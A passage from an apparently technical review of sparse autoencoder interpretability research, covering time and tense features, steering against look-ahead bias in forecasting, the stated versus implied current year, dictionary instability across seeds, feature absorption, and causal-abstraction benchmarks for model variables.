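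Setting the features to zero lowered accuracy on their own tense by only 2 or 3 points. The model could have the same information elsewhere, as Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest, or it might hardly use these features for the task. The English features also had some effect in German, where the present-tense features raised accuracy on present-tense questions from 0.61 to 0.72, but the future-tense features lowered accuracy on future-tense questions from 0.43 to 0.36.

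Brinkmann and colleagues have better evidence that a feature can control tense, because they changed a single feature and checked the tense of the resulting translation. They also found several past-tense features that were influential in nearly all the languages they tested. But a feature that changes the tense of a translation might not affect the model's estimate of the date.

### Keeping a forecast in the past

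One practical use of time features is to make a model reason as if it were at an earlier date. Suppose an investor tests how well a model predicts mergers by asking it to forecast from January 2018. If the training data include the mergers of 2019, the model can recall them instead of predicting them, a problem called look-ahead bias.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, tried to reduce how much Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rely on remembered outcomes. They looked for features using old questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They treated a model as reasoning from what people knew at the time if it picked the market's favorite then, and as remembering if it picked the actual outcome when that wasn't the favorite. They asked each question four times, kept the questions that got the same answer every time, and ranked features by how much more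 often they were active in one case than in the other.

For Gemma, Merchant and Levy discarded candidates that seemed tied to the particular questions, such as one labeled "dates like 2023", and were left with five features. Amplifying features didn't reliably reduce look-ahead bias on the market questions. They suspect that both signs of bias were too noisy and that multiple-choice answers are hard to steer. They then tried open-ended questions about which companies a firm would want to buy and what would drive a drug company's growth. They counted an answer as biased if it named the company the firm later bought, or a drug or commercial detail that wasn't public at the time.

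On these questions, one of the five Gemma features, labeled "by and before", made the model respect a date. The other four had labels such as "years and dates" and "calendar year durations", so a mention of years in the label didn't predict which feature would work. None of the features associated with look-ahead bias had a useful effect.

In Qwen, steering a feature in layer 48 also reduced the bias. Without steering, the model named Activision Blizzard as a target for Microsoft in 7 of 8 answers dated January 2021, a year before the deal became public. Setting the feature to a high value reduced this to 3 of 8. For Viasat and Inmarsat, the number fell from 5 to 2. Scores on general reasoning tests stayed broadly stable at strengths that reduced the bias a lot. At very high strengths, however, single Chinese characters appeared inside English words, a problem not reflected in the test scores.

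The steered model could still recall the Activision deal. In one answer, its reasoning mentions the deal but gives the announcement date as April 2022 (it was January 2022). It then concludes that nobody could have known about the deal in January 2021, and recommends Discord instead. So, at least in this case, the feature seems to affect whether the model uses information it can recall.

Steering might also lower the measured bias by making the model worse at recalling mergers in general, which is harder to rule out. Asking the steered model about mergers from before the chosen date would test this. If it still recalled those correctly but stopped naming later ones, the feature would be affecting how the model treats the date. The failed features are a partial control, since amplifying them did not have the same effect, but Merchant and Levy don't report results for random features of matched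 strength.

### Two current years

The simplest explanation of how a model respects a date would be that it has an internal value for the current year and compares other dates with it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether there is a single such value for a feature to represent. The study doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, so it isn't direct evidence about dictionary features.

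They measured the current year in two ways. For the implied year, the model continues "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and the researchers compare the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first one for which the past tense is less likely:

$$y_{\text{implied}} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

For the stated year, they simply ask the model what year it is, in ten different ways, and average the answers.

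Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the date at which the training data ended. In OLMo2 1B, whose training data are public, it moved from 2021 after the first stage of training to 2023 after the second. Counting which verbs followed phrases like "In 2015 there" in samples of the training text gave 2020 and 2024 for the two stages. The model might therefore have learned which tense goes with each year without storing a current year.

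OLMo2 1B began to state a consistent year later, during instruction training, when it was trained on example instructions and answers. Before this training, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterward, it answered 2023 to all ten. When the researchers removed every example containing a year from the training, the model still gave the same answer to all ten prompts, but that answer was 2021. The years in the examples therefore helped determine which year the model stated.

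### A direction for years

van Adrichem and colleagues then used interchange interventions, which swap only the part of an activation thought to hold a variable, to find out how OLMo2 7B chooses the tense. They used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction at the last token of the year. Swapping the value along it between "In 1850, there" and "In 2900, there", for example, should swap the tenses. They found such a direction at layers 4 to 22.

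Several controls support the result. A random direction was 14% accurate, which is the share of pairs where the tense doesn't change. The search found nothing in a model with random weights, so the search wasn't creating the effect. Taking the value from phrases without a number, such as "In summary there", worked at most 46% of the time.

But in the early layers, the direction also works for numbers that aren't dates. The researchers took the direction's value at the last number in sums such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" and put it into a sentence about a year. This changed the tense as predicted in 100% of cases at layer 4, 91% at layer 8, 72% at layer 16 and 35% at layer 20. The early layers seem to represent something like the size of a four-digit number, which becomes more specific to dates in later layers. A researcher who saw only top activating examples from ordinary text might reasonably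 label the early direction "year", since most four-digit numbers of this size are years.

The test also can't show that the direction distinguishes one year from another. The output has only two values, past or not past, so a direction that encoded only whether a date was before or after about 2023 would pass. A test whose output depended on the exact year would be stricter.

This direction also doesn't hold the current year. Suppose the model chooses the past tense when the year $y$ in the prompt is less than a threshold $c$, its current year. The swap changes $y$, or the result of comparing $y$ with $c$, but not $c$ itself. The threshold could be part of the weights that turn a year into a tense, rather than in the activations.

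Van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent mechanism for the stated year. They switched off attention or MLP outputs at a single token, five layers at a time, and measured the effect on the answer. The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, and the other important tokens and layers changed with the wording. In the same kind of test for the implied year, the year's own tokens mattered in early layers and the final token mattered in later ones.

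### Changing one year without the other

If both answers came from one value, changing it should change both. The researchers tried this on versions of OLMo2 1B with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), with further training on data in which they had shifted all the years, and with direct edits to the model's weights. These are the results for two of the target years:

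| Method | Stated (target 1988) | Implied (target 1988) | Stated (target 2041) | Implied (target 2041) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt naming the year | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Training on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Weight edit for the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit for the implied year | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

The system prompt results are for a model trained to expect such a prompt. Across the 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, the prompt changed the stated year to the exact target 94.6% of the time, but the implied year only 1.7% of the time. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

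The weight edits are the strongest evidence that the stated and implied years are separate, because each edit changes one year and barely affects the other. An edit can move the implied year to 1988 while the model still says that it is 2023. If both years depended on the same value and the implied year were only harder to move, that could explain why the prompt failed, but not this result.

The separation is less complete in some larger models. A system prompt correctly changed Qwen 3.5 27B's stated year every time and its implied year 53.3% of the time. In Gemma 3 4B, the prompt worked more often for the implied year (39.9%) than for the stated year (23.1%). Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the prompt almost never changed the implied year of Qwen 3.5 9B. The researchers didn't edit the weights of these models, so it's unclear whether the stated and implied years share more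 of a mechanism in the models where prompting works better.

Other prompts about the present give different results again. The OLMo2 models mostly continued "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there" in the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, after their training data ends. The versions without instruction training were also asked for the most recent winner of a prize or host of an event. They gave the answer that was current at the end of their data only 4% of the time, and a real but older one 81% of the time, possibly because older answers are more common in the training text.

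A feature labeled "year" can therefore be real and have a large effect on one task without being a single variable that controls all of a model's behavior about time. The general features in Gemma may help it find the award winner for 2020 but have no role in choosing between "was" and "will". Nobody has tested this directly, but an easy test would be to reverse those features while Gemma completes "In 1990 there" and "In 2040 there", and then ask it what year it is.

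## How much of a feature comes from the dictionary and not from the model?

Every language or time feature described so far comes from a trained dictionary, and a different dictionary for the same activations might not contain it. Which features appear can depend on the dictionary's size, random initialization, sparsity constraint and training text, and on the way standard autoencoders treat each token separately.

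### A bigger dictionary has different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that real dictionaries don't provide a canonical set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its units can be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's own units.

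Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from a larger one. If adding a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, the feature carries information that was missing. If it makes them worse, the dictionary already had that information and the new feature duplicates it. In tests on GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features, a feature usually helped if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and where it was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the dictionary that had the feature.

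The remaining features were mostly finer or combined versions of existing ones. To see why combinations form, suppose a model has separate directions for ten languages and seven weekdays. A dictionary with 17 features can represent "lundi" with two of them, French and Monday. A dictionary with 70 features can have one for every combination, so it needs only the "Monday in French" feature. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ for the separate features but only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ for the combined one. The larger dictionary therefore gets a lower loss with features that don't match the model's separate language and weekday directions.

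Leask and colleagues looked for features that could be split into parts by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 entries, used about four of them per direction, and explained 55% of the variance. The direction for Albert Einstein split into entries for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system included an entry for Californian cities. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

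Many features in a large dictionary can be split into parts, but those parts may not be the model's units either. The second autoencoder leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained and, like the first, is trained to represent its inputs as sparse sums. Its entries also closely resembled those of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features, so the procedure may mostly re-express a large dictionary in terms of a small one.

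Counts of language features are hard to interpret because they may depend on the dictionary's width as well as on the model. Andrylie and colleagues counted only features active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language. In a wider dictionary, a Spanish feature might split into several narrower ones that all fall below that threshold, so the count would drop even though the model was the same.

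### The same training with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both methods paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a 131,000-feature autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

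With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unmatched features had good labels. One, with a detection score of 0.87, was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its closest partner in another dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside words.

Dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared fewer features when they were larger or had more active features per token, and more when they were trained longer. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Finding similar features in several Gemma Scope dictionaries is therefore weak evidence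 that the features would appear with a different seed.

A feature might fail to reappear because the new dictionary misses that part of the activations, or because it covers the same part with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to tell these apart. For each feature $i$ in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other $N = 95$ that contain a similar direction:

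$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_j \cos\bigl(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr]$$

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The average is much higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because this test compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries.

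The unstable features covered a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and that part was largely the same in every run. Training seems to find the same region each time but divide it differently. This could easily happen with weekdays. If they lie in a plane, many sets of directions cover it equally well, so the direction for Tuesday could change with the seed while the plane stays the same.

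Other design choices can make dictionaries more consistent. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable choices, and argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely. The score is an average correlation, not the share of features that recur.

### A French feature that misses a French word

The sparsity penalty can also create gaps in a feature. Suppose a model has one direction for French, $(1, 0)$, and another for the word "avec" (with), $(0, 1)$. The activation on "avec" is then $(1, 1)$, since the word is French. An accurate dictionary would represent this with two active features, but an autoencoder can turn its "avec" feature to point along $(1, 1)$ and leave the French feature inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect, with one active feature instead of two. The French feature then activates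 on other French words but, for no obvious reason, not on "avec".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first reproduced what they call absorption using four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. But when the second occurred only together with the first, the first feature became inactive whenever both occurred, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the two.

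The researchers then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. One feature in layer 3 is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for words starting with S. This is about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but removing everything except its starts-with-S component had no significant effect. The model still had the first-letter information, but it was in a feature whose label doesn't mention it.

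Absorption makes a property harder to find than ordinary feature splitting does, because parts of the property end up in features for many individual words. In a case of ordinary splitting, one dictionary had separate features for capital L and lowercase l, which are easy to find and together cover the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

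The experiments were about spelling, but the same mechanism could affect tests of language features. The French feature has a strength of 0 on "avec", so subtracting it there changes nothing, while directional ablation still removes the French part. A researcher using subtraction might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the French direction on that word.

Absorption might also help explain why English features are so weak. A dictionary trained mostly on English has many features for English words and phrases, and each implies that the text is English. If they all absorb some of the English direction, a general English feature would be useful on few of the remaining tokens. One could test this by checking whether features for English words also point along the average difference between English and other languages.

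### Random models and random dictionaries

A dictionary can contain features that come from the text and not from anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that label scores are nearly the same for autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers and on transformers with random weights. The two differed more clearly in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of trained Pythia models, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

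A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own vector, and an autoencoder can learn to detect that vector. When the researchers replaced a token's vector with new noise each time the token occurred, label scores fell to about chance.

Some language features are probably better evidence of learning than others. A feature for the token "de" would not be surprising in a fully random transformer, but a feature active on most Spanish words would be, because the vectors for words like "perro" and "gato" (dog and cat) are unrelated. One of the random versions randomized only the layers and kept the trained token vectors, which may already group Spanish words together, so it would be a stricter control for language features. If the same Spanish feature appeared there, the layers wouldn't have had to learn anything to produce it.

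The opposite control keeps the trained model and makes part of the dictionary random. Korznikov and colleagues found that such dictionaries often did about as well as ordinary ones, but the results depend on which part was random:

| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Score for targeted edits (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions held near a random start | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
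| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The dictionaries that matched ordinary ones on edits had directions that stayed near a random start, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These dictionaries can still learn a lot about the model, because a direction can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. It could then have an overlap of about 0.6 with a useful direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma 2 2B. Dictionaries with completely random directions did clearly worse on edits, though their scores are still high enough to be worrying.

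The probing benchmark in these experiments includes language identification among its five kinds of task. On average over these tasks, the best single feature from a dictionary with fixed random directions was as accurate as the best one from an ordinary dictionary (0.70 in one comparison, where guessing gives 0.50). With 73,728 features to choose from, some will separate the categories by luck. One of the partly random dictionaries had a feature labeled "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

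Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders in general.

### Treating each token separately

A French text is usually French from beginning to end, but a standard autoencoder encodes each token separately and adds up the losses. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to an assumption about language. Minimising the loss is like finding the most probable feature strengths $\mathbf{f}_t$ at each token $t$ under the prior

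$$P(\mathbf{f}_1, \dots, \mathbf{f}_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\bigl(-\lambda R(\mathbf{f}_t)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Because this is a product over tokens, the features active on one token carry no information about those active on the next. The expected number of active features is also the same at the start of a text as at the end.

Real activations don't fit this assumption. The number of dimensions needed to describe them grows over the course of a text, and up to 80% of the variance in an activation lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, 500 random vectors would cover only about 22% by chance.

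An ordinary autoencoder can still learn a French feature, because the activation at each token includes information from earlier tokens. But training doesn't reward the feature for staying active. This may be one reason the Korean feature described earlier is active on only about 27% of Korean tokens.

Researchers have proposed several designs that use the order of tokens. They often call these designs "temporal", which refers to position in a text, not to dates. A feature for Tuesday is about time but may be active on just one token. A feature for French can stay active for pages, though it isn't about time. A feature for stories set in the 1850s could be about time and also stay active for pages.

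Lubana and colleagues divide each activation into two perpendicular parts. A learned attention mechanism predicts one part from earlier activations, and a sparse code represents what is new at the current token. In their tests, the predictable part followed the boundaries between events in stories and matched the correct parse of sentences that initially mislead the reader. But only the new part is sparse, so the method doesn't express the slow-moving information as a short list of features.

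Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep a sparse dictionary but reserve 20% of its features for information that lasts. These features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the other 80% fill in what is missing. An extra loss rewards the lasting features for being similar on neighboring tokens. For a batch of $N$ texts, with $\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}$ the strengths of these features at token $t$ of text $i$ and $s$ the cosine similarity, half of this loss is

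$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\bigl(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\bigl(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)}, \mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

and the other half is the same with the two tokens exchanged. The denominator prevents the features from simply staying the same everywhere. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts gives a loss of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69.

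In probing tests on exam questions, features from the new dictionaries did much better than those from ordinary ones at identifying the subject and which question a token came from, and about as well at identifying its part of speech. The improvement at identifying the question is partly built in, because the extra loss rewards features for telling texts apart. The loss would also reward a language feature if the batch contained several languages, even though language isn't part of a text's meaning.

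Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training determine how long each feature lasts. They first checked whether features in ordinary dictionaries persist. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be how far the activation at token $t$ reaches along the direction of feature $j$, and let $\bar{p}_j$ be its average over all tokens. The persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\bigr] - \bar{p}_j}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\bigr] - \bar{p}_j}$$

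If a feature's average value is 2, its value when active is 10, and its value ten tokens later is 6, then $R_j(10) = 4/8 = 0.5$. Features persisted longer in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, and persistence varied widely between features.

Their autoencoder gives each feature a state $h_j$, which combines its previous value with the new activity $a_j$ on the current token:

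$$h_j^{(t)} = a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\bigl(h_j^{(t-1)} - a_j^{(t)}\bigr)$$

The decoder uses these states to reconstruct the activation, and training adjusts $\lambda_j$ for every feature. Half of an old state is gone after one token when $\lambda_j = 0.5$, and after 69 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.99$. Most features decayed quickly. A probe using the slowest features could predict a passage's subject nearly as well as a probe using features chosen with the subject labels. The slow features also kept signs of a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in the text that a model reads) detectable over long contexts. The method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders.

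A disadvantage of slow features is that they can persist after a text changes language. If a text switches from French to English, a French feature with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ still has about 61% of its strength 50 tokens later, even if the model's activations no longer contain anything French. Luo and colleagues point out that training favors a high $\lambda_j$ only when it improves reconstruction, but this holds on average, not at every token. After the switch, the feature's strength is partly what the dictionary has carried over from earlier tokens, so subtracting the feature could remove something that isn't in the activation.

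### Are language features among the stable ones?

The features that researchers study may be more reliable than the average feature. In the GPT-2 experiment, stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones (on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%), and some were also much stronger. Removing stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for the difference in frequency. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatic labels for unstable features but only 11% of those for stable ones.

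Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would recur under other seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, frequency scored 0.61 and average strength when active scored 0.78. The best single predictor was similarity to the ten nearest features in the same dictionary, at 0.82. This surprised the researchers, who had expected crowded features to be less stable. Stability also depended on the training settings. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the features were stable, but with 256, only 3% were, and most of that dictionary was hardly ever active.

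By these measures, language features should be fairly stable. Deng and colleagues selected theirs for strength, and Andrylie and colleagues required theirs to be active on more than 10% of tokens, over 20 times the average for stable features in GPT-2. The stability of time features is harder to predict. A feature for years ending in 7 depends on a short string, as many unstable features do, but weekday features probably have close neighbors in the dictionary, and features with close neighbors tend to be stable.

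Deng, Andrylie, Wong and their colleagues also found language features in several different models and dictionaries. This is some evidence that the features come from the models, but a search through tens of thousands of features will nearly always find one that appears to respond to French. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models from different families, and it explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Different models can therefore share a list of features, but training a single dictionary encourages this, so the result doesn't show that dictionaries trained separately would find the same list.

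None of the studies cited here measures how often language or time features as a group recur in dictionaries that differ only in their training seed. The closest result is that the Arabic-script feature from 2023 had a similar counterpart in a second transformer. One could measure recurrence by selecting French features in one dictionary and looking for them in others trained with different seeds, using other features that fire equally often as a control.

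Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even a high recurrence rate wouldn't show that the features have the right labels. Absorption, for example, comes from the sparsity penalty, so a French feature could reappear under every seed and still be inactive on "avec" each time.

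## When does a feature count as one of the model's own variables?

A feature counts as one of the model's own variables only if it plays the same role inside the model that the variable plays in an explanation of the model's behaviour. Causal abstraction, a theory of what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation, makes this requirement exact. A feature could reappear in every dictionary with a correct label and still fail the requirement, because it plays no part in what the model does with the property its label names.

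Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables plus a rule for working out each one from the others. The earlier formula for the next word, $g(\text{meaning}, \text{language})$, is a small causal model. A mapping $\tau$ then reads the values of the variables off the network's activations. The network implements the causal model if

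$$\tau\bigl(\text{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)\bigr) = \text{Run}\bigl(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model, $i$ is a change made inside the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the causal model. Changing the network and then reading off the variables must give the same result as changing the variables directly. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions.

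A variable can be spread across several units of the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether two numbers are equal. One unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. If the numbers are equal, both units are 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is positive. The variable "same" is whether the two units match, so it depends on both. In a network trained on a similar task, no set of units matched the variables, but the researchers found a match after rotating the activations.

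They also give three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Suppose an English sentence full of French names sets a model's language variable to French, and the model continues in French. We would naturally call this a mistake, but a variable defined as "French, or English with many French names" would fit the model perfectly and never be wrong. Calling it a mistake therefore means preferring the simpler causal model even though it fits slightly less well.

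### A swap between French and English

Suppose the base is a French prompt that asks for an answer in French. The source is an English prompt that asks for the opposite of "hot" and wants an answer in English. A researcher copies only the proposed language variable from the source into the base. The right outcome depends on whether this is the language the model is supposed to write or the language it is reading:

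| What the French prompt asks | No swap | Language to write swapped | Language being read swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of "petit" | grand | large | grand |
| The number of days in a week | sept | seven | sept |
| The capital of Peru | Lima | Lima | Lima |
| The language of this prompt | français | French | anglais |

"Cold" or "froid" in the first row would mean the swap had brought over the content of the English prompt. Any other answer to the question about Peru would mean the swap had damaged something unrelated. The last row separates the two kinds of language variable, which most of the steering experiments can't do. The same swap should work in reverse, and between French and German with no English involved. All this assumes that the model has already worked out what the question means by the layer where the swap happens.

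None of the experiments on language features described so far amounts to this test. The language swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest, but it used strengths far outside the normal range instead of values from the other run.

### Swapping facts about cities

Researchers have run this kind of test on a large scale with facts about cities and other things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give Llama 2 7B a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and copy in the proposed continent feature from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave "French" alone. The score is the average of the two success rates:

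$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{target fact changed as predicted} + \text{other facts unchanged}\bigr)$$

"Language" in this test means the language people speak in a city, not the language of the text. The dataset also covers the birth and award years of Nobel laureates and the past tense of verbs.

On cities and other entities held back from training, sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6% and individual neurons scored 52.2%. (In these benchmarks, a neuron is one of the numbers in an activation.) A subspace learned by distributed alignment search scored 56.5%, or 60.1% when its training also penalised changes to the other facts. Doing nothing would score about 50%, since it changes none of the target facts and keeps all the others. The autoencoder features were no better than this baseline, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose them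 with a classifier and chose the neurons by the effects of swaps. They also passed the activations through the autoencoder without adding back its reconstruction error.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the first of these disadvantages by also using swaps to select features. They took 40 cities and tried to change the country without changing the continent, and the reverse. Neurons and the best of four dictionaries each scored about 70%, while learned subspaces scored about 95%. At layer 1, swapping the best dictionary's country features gave the right country 95% of the time but kept the right continent only 51% of the time.

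To change the country, the method replaced 89% of the neurons or roughly 70% of the active dictionary features, far more than a single "country" unit. Even the best subspace in *RAVEL* took up about 4% of the activation's dimensions, or roughly 160 directions in Llama 2 7B.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, extended the comparison to newer models and more tasks. These are the percentages of swaps that gave the predicted output in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

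| Variable | Learned subspace | Neurons | Dictionary features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language spoken in a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right answer, multiple choice | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
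| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Dictionary features do worse than neurons in every row. On Gemma 2 2B the two are closer for cities (59% and 58% for language at the best layer), but neurons are again clearly better on the multiple-choice questions. The Llama Scope autoencoders' poor reconstructions may partly explain the low scores on Llama.

As expected, the learned subspaces perform best, because distributed alignment search builds each one for the variable being tested. The comparison between features and neurons matters more, because neither was designed to match these variables and the same procedure selected from each. If a dictionary had separated the model's variables, selecting them from its features should have been easier than selecting them from neurons.

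For cities, half the swaps in *MIB* should leave the answer unchanged, so doing nothing again scores about 50%. The learned subspace's average of 63% for language is therefore not very good either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores from a team that added a non-linear step to the training of the subspace. For Llama, the team's two methods averaged 72% for language, 70% for country and 83–84% for continent. The more elaborate method, which trains an extra small network, did no better on cities than the simpler one. The shared task received no new entries based on sparse autoencoders.

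### When the causal model is wrong

A good feature can still score low if the facts being tested are hard to separate. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders, and gives the example of an edit that changes the country of Paris to Japan but leaves its language as French. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were among the hardest pairs of facts to separate, even for the best method, while language and continent could be separated.

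The model may work out a city's language from its country. If so, a swap that changes Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. The benchmark counts this language change as an error because its causal model treats country and language as separate variables. A feature that fails under this causal model could pass under one in which language depends on country.

The carried digit may be a similar case. Every method did badly on it, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable. The circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in *Arithmetic in the Wild* also suggest a way of adding unlike the one taught in schools.

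### When the mapping does the work

The mappings so far have been simple ones, either a choice of neurons or features or a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this simplicity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any one-to-one mapping is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations, and that every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.

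The weekday questions show how this can happen. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to all 49 questions, using an unrelated activation for each one. An unrestricted mapping can give each activation a label, such as (Monday, 2) for "Two days after Monday is". To swap in Friday as the starting day, it changes the label to (Friday, 2) and looks up the activation with that label, which is the one for "Two days after Friday is". The model then answers Sunday, as predicted. Every swap succeeds, but the starting-day variable exists only in the mapping, because the model has no representation of the starting day that is shared across questions.

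A linear swap generally can't do this, because it keeps part of one activation and takes the rest from another, so it can't retrieve a third.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the model should answer "Juana". The proposed variable was the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, swaps were 100% accurate in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear mappings, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

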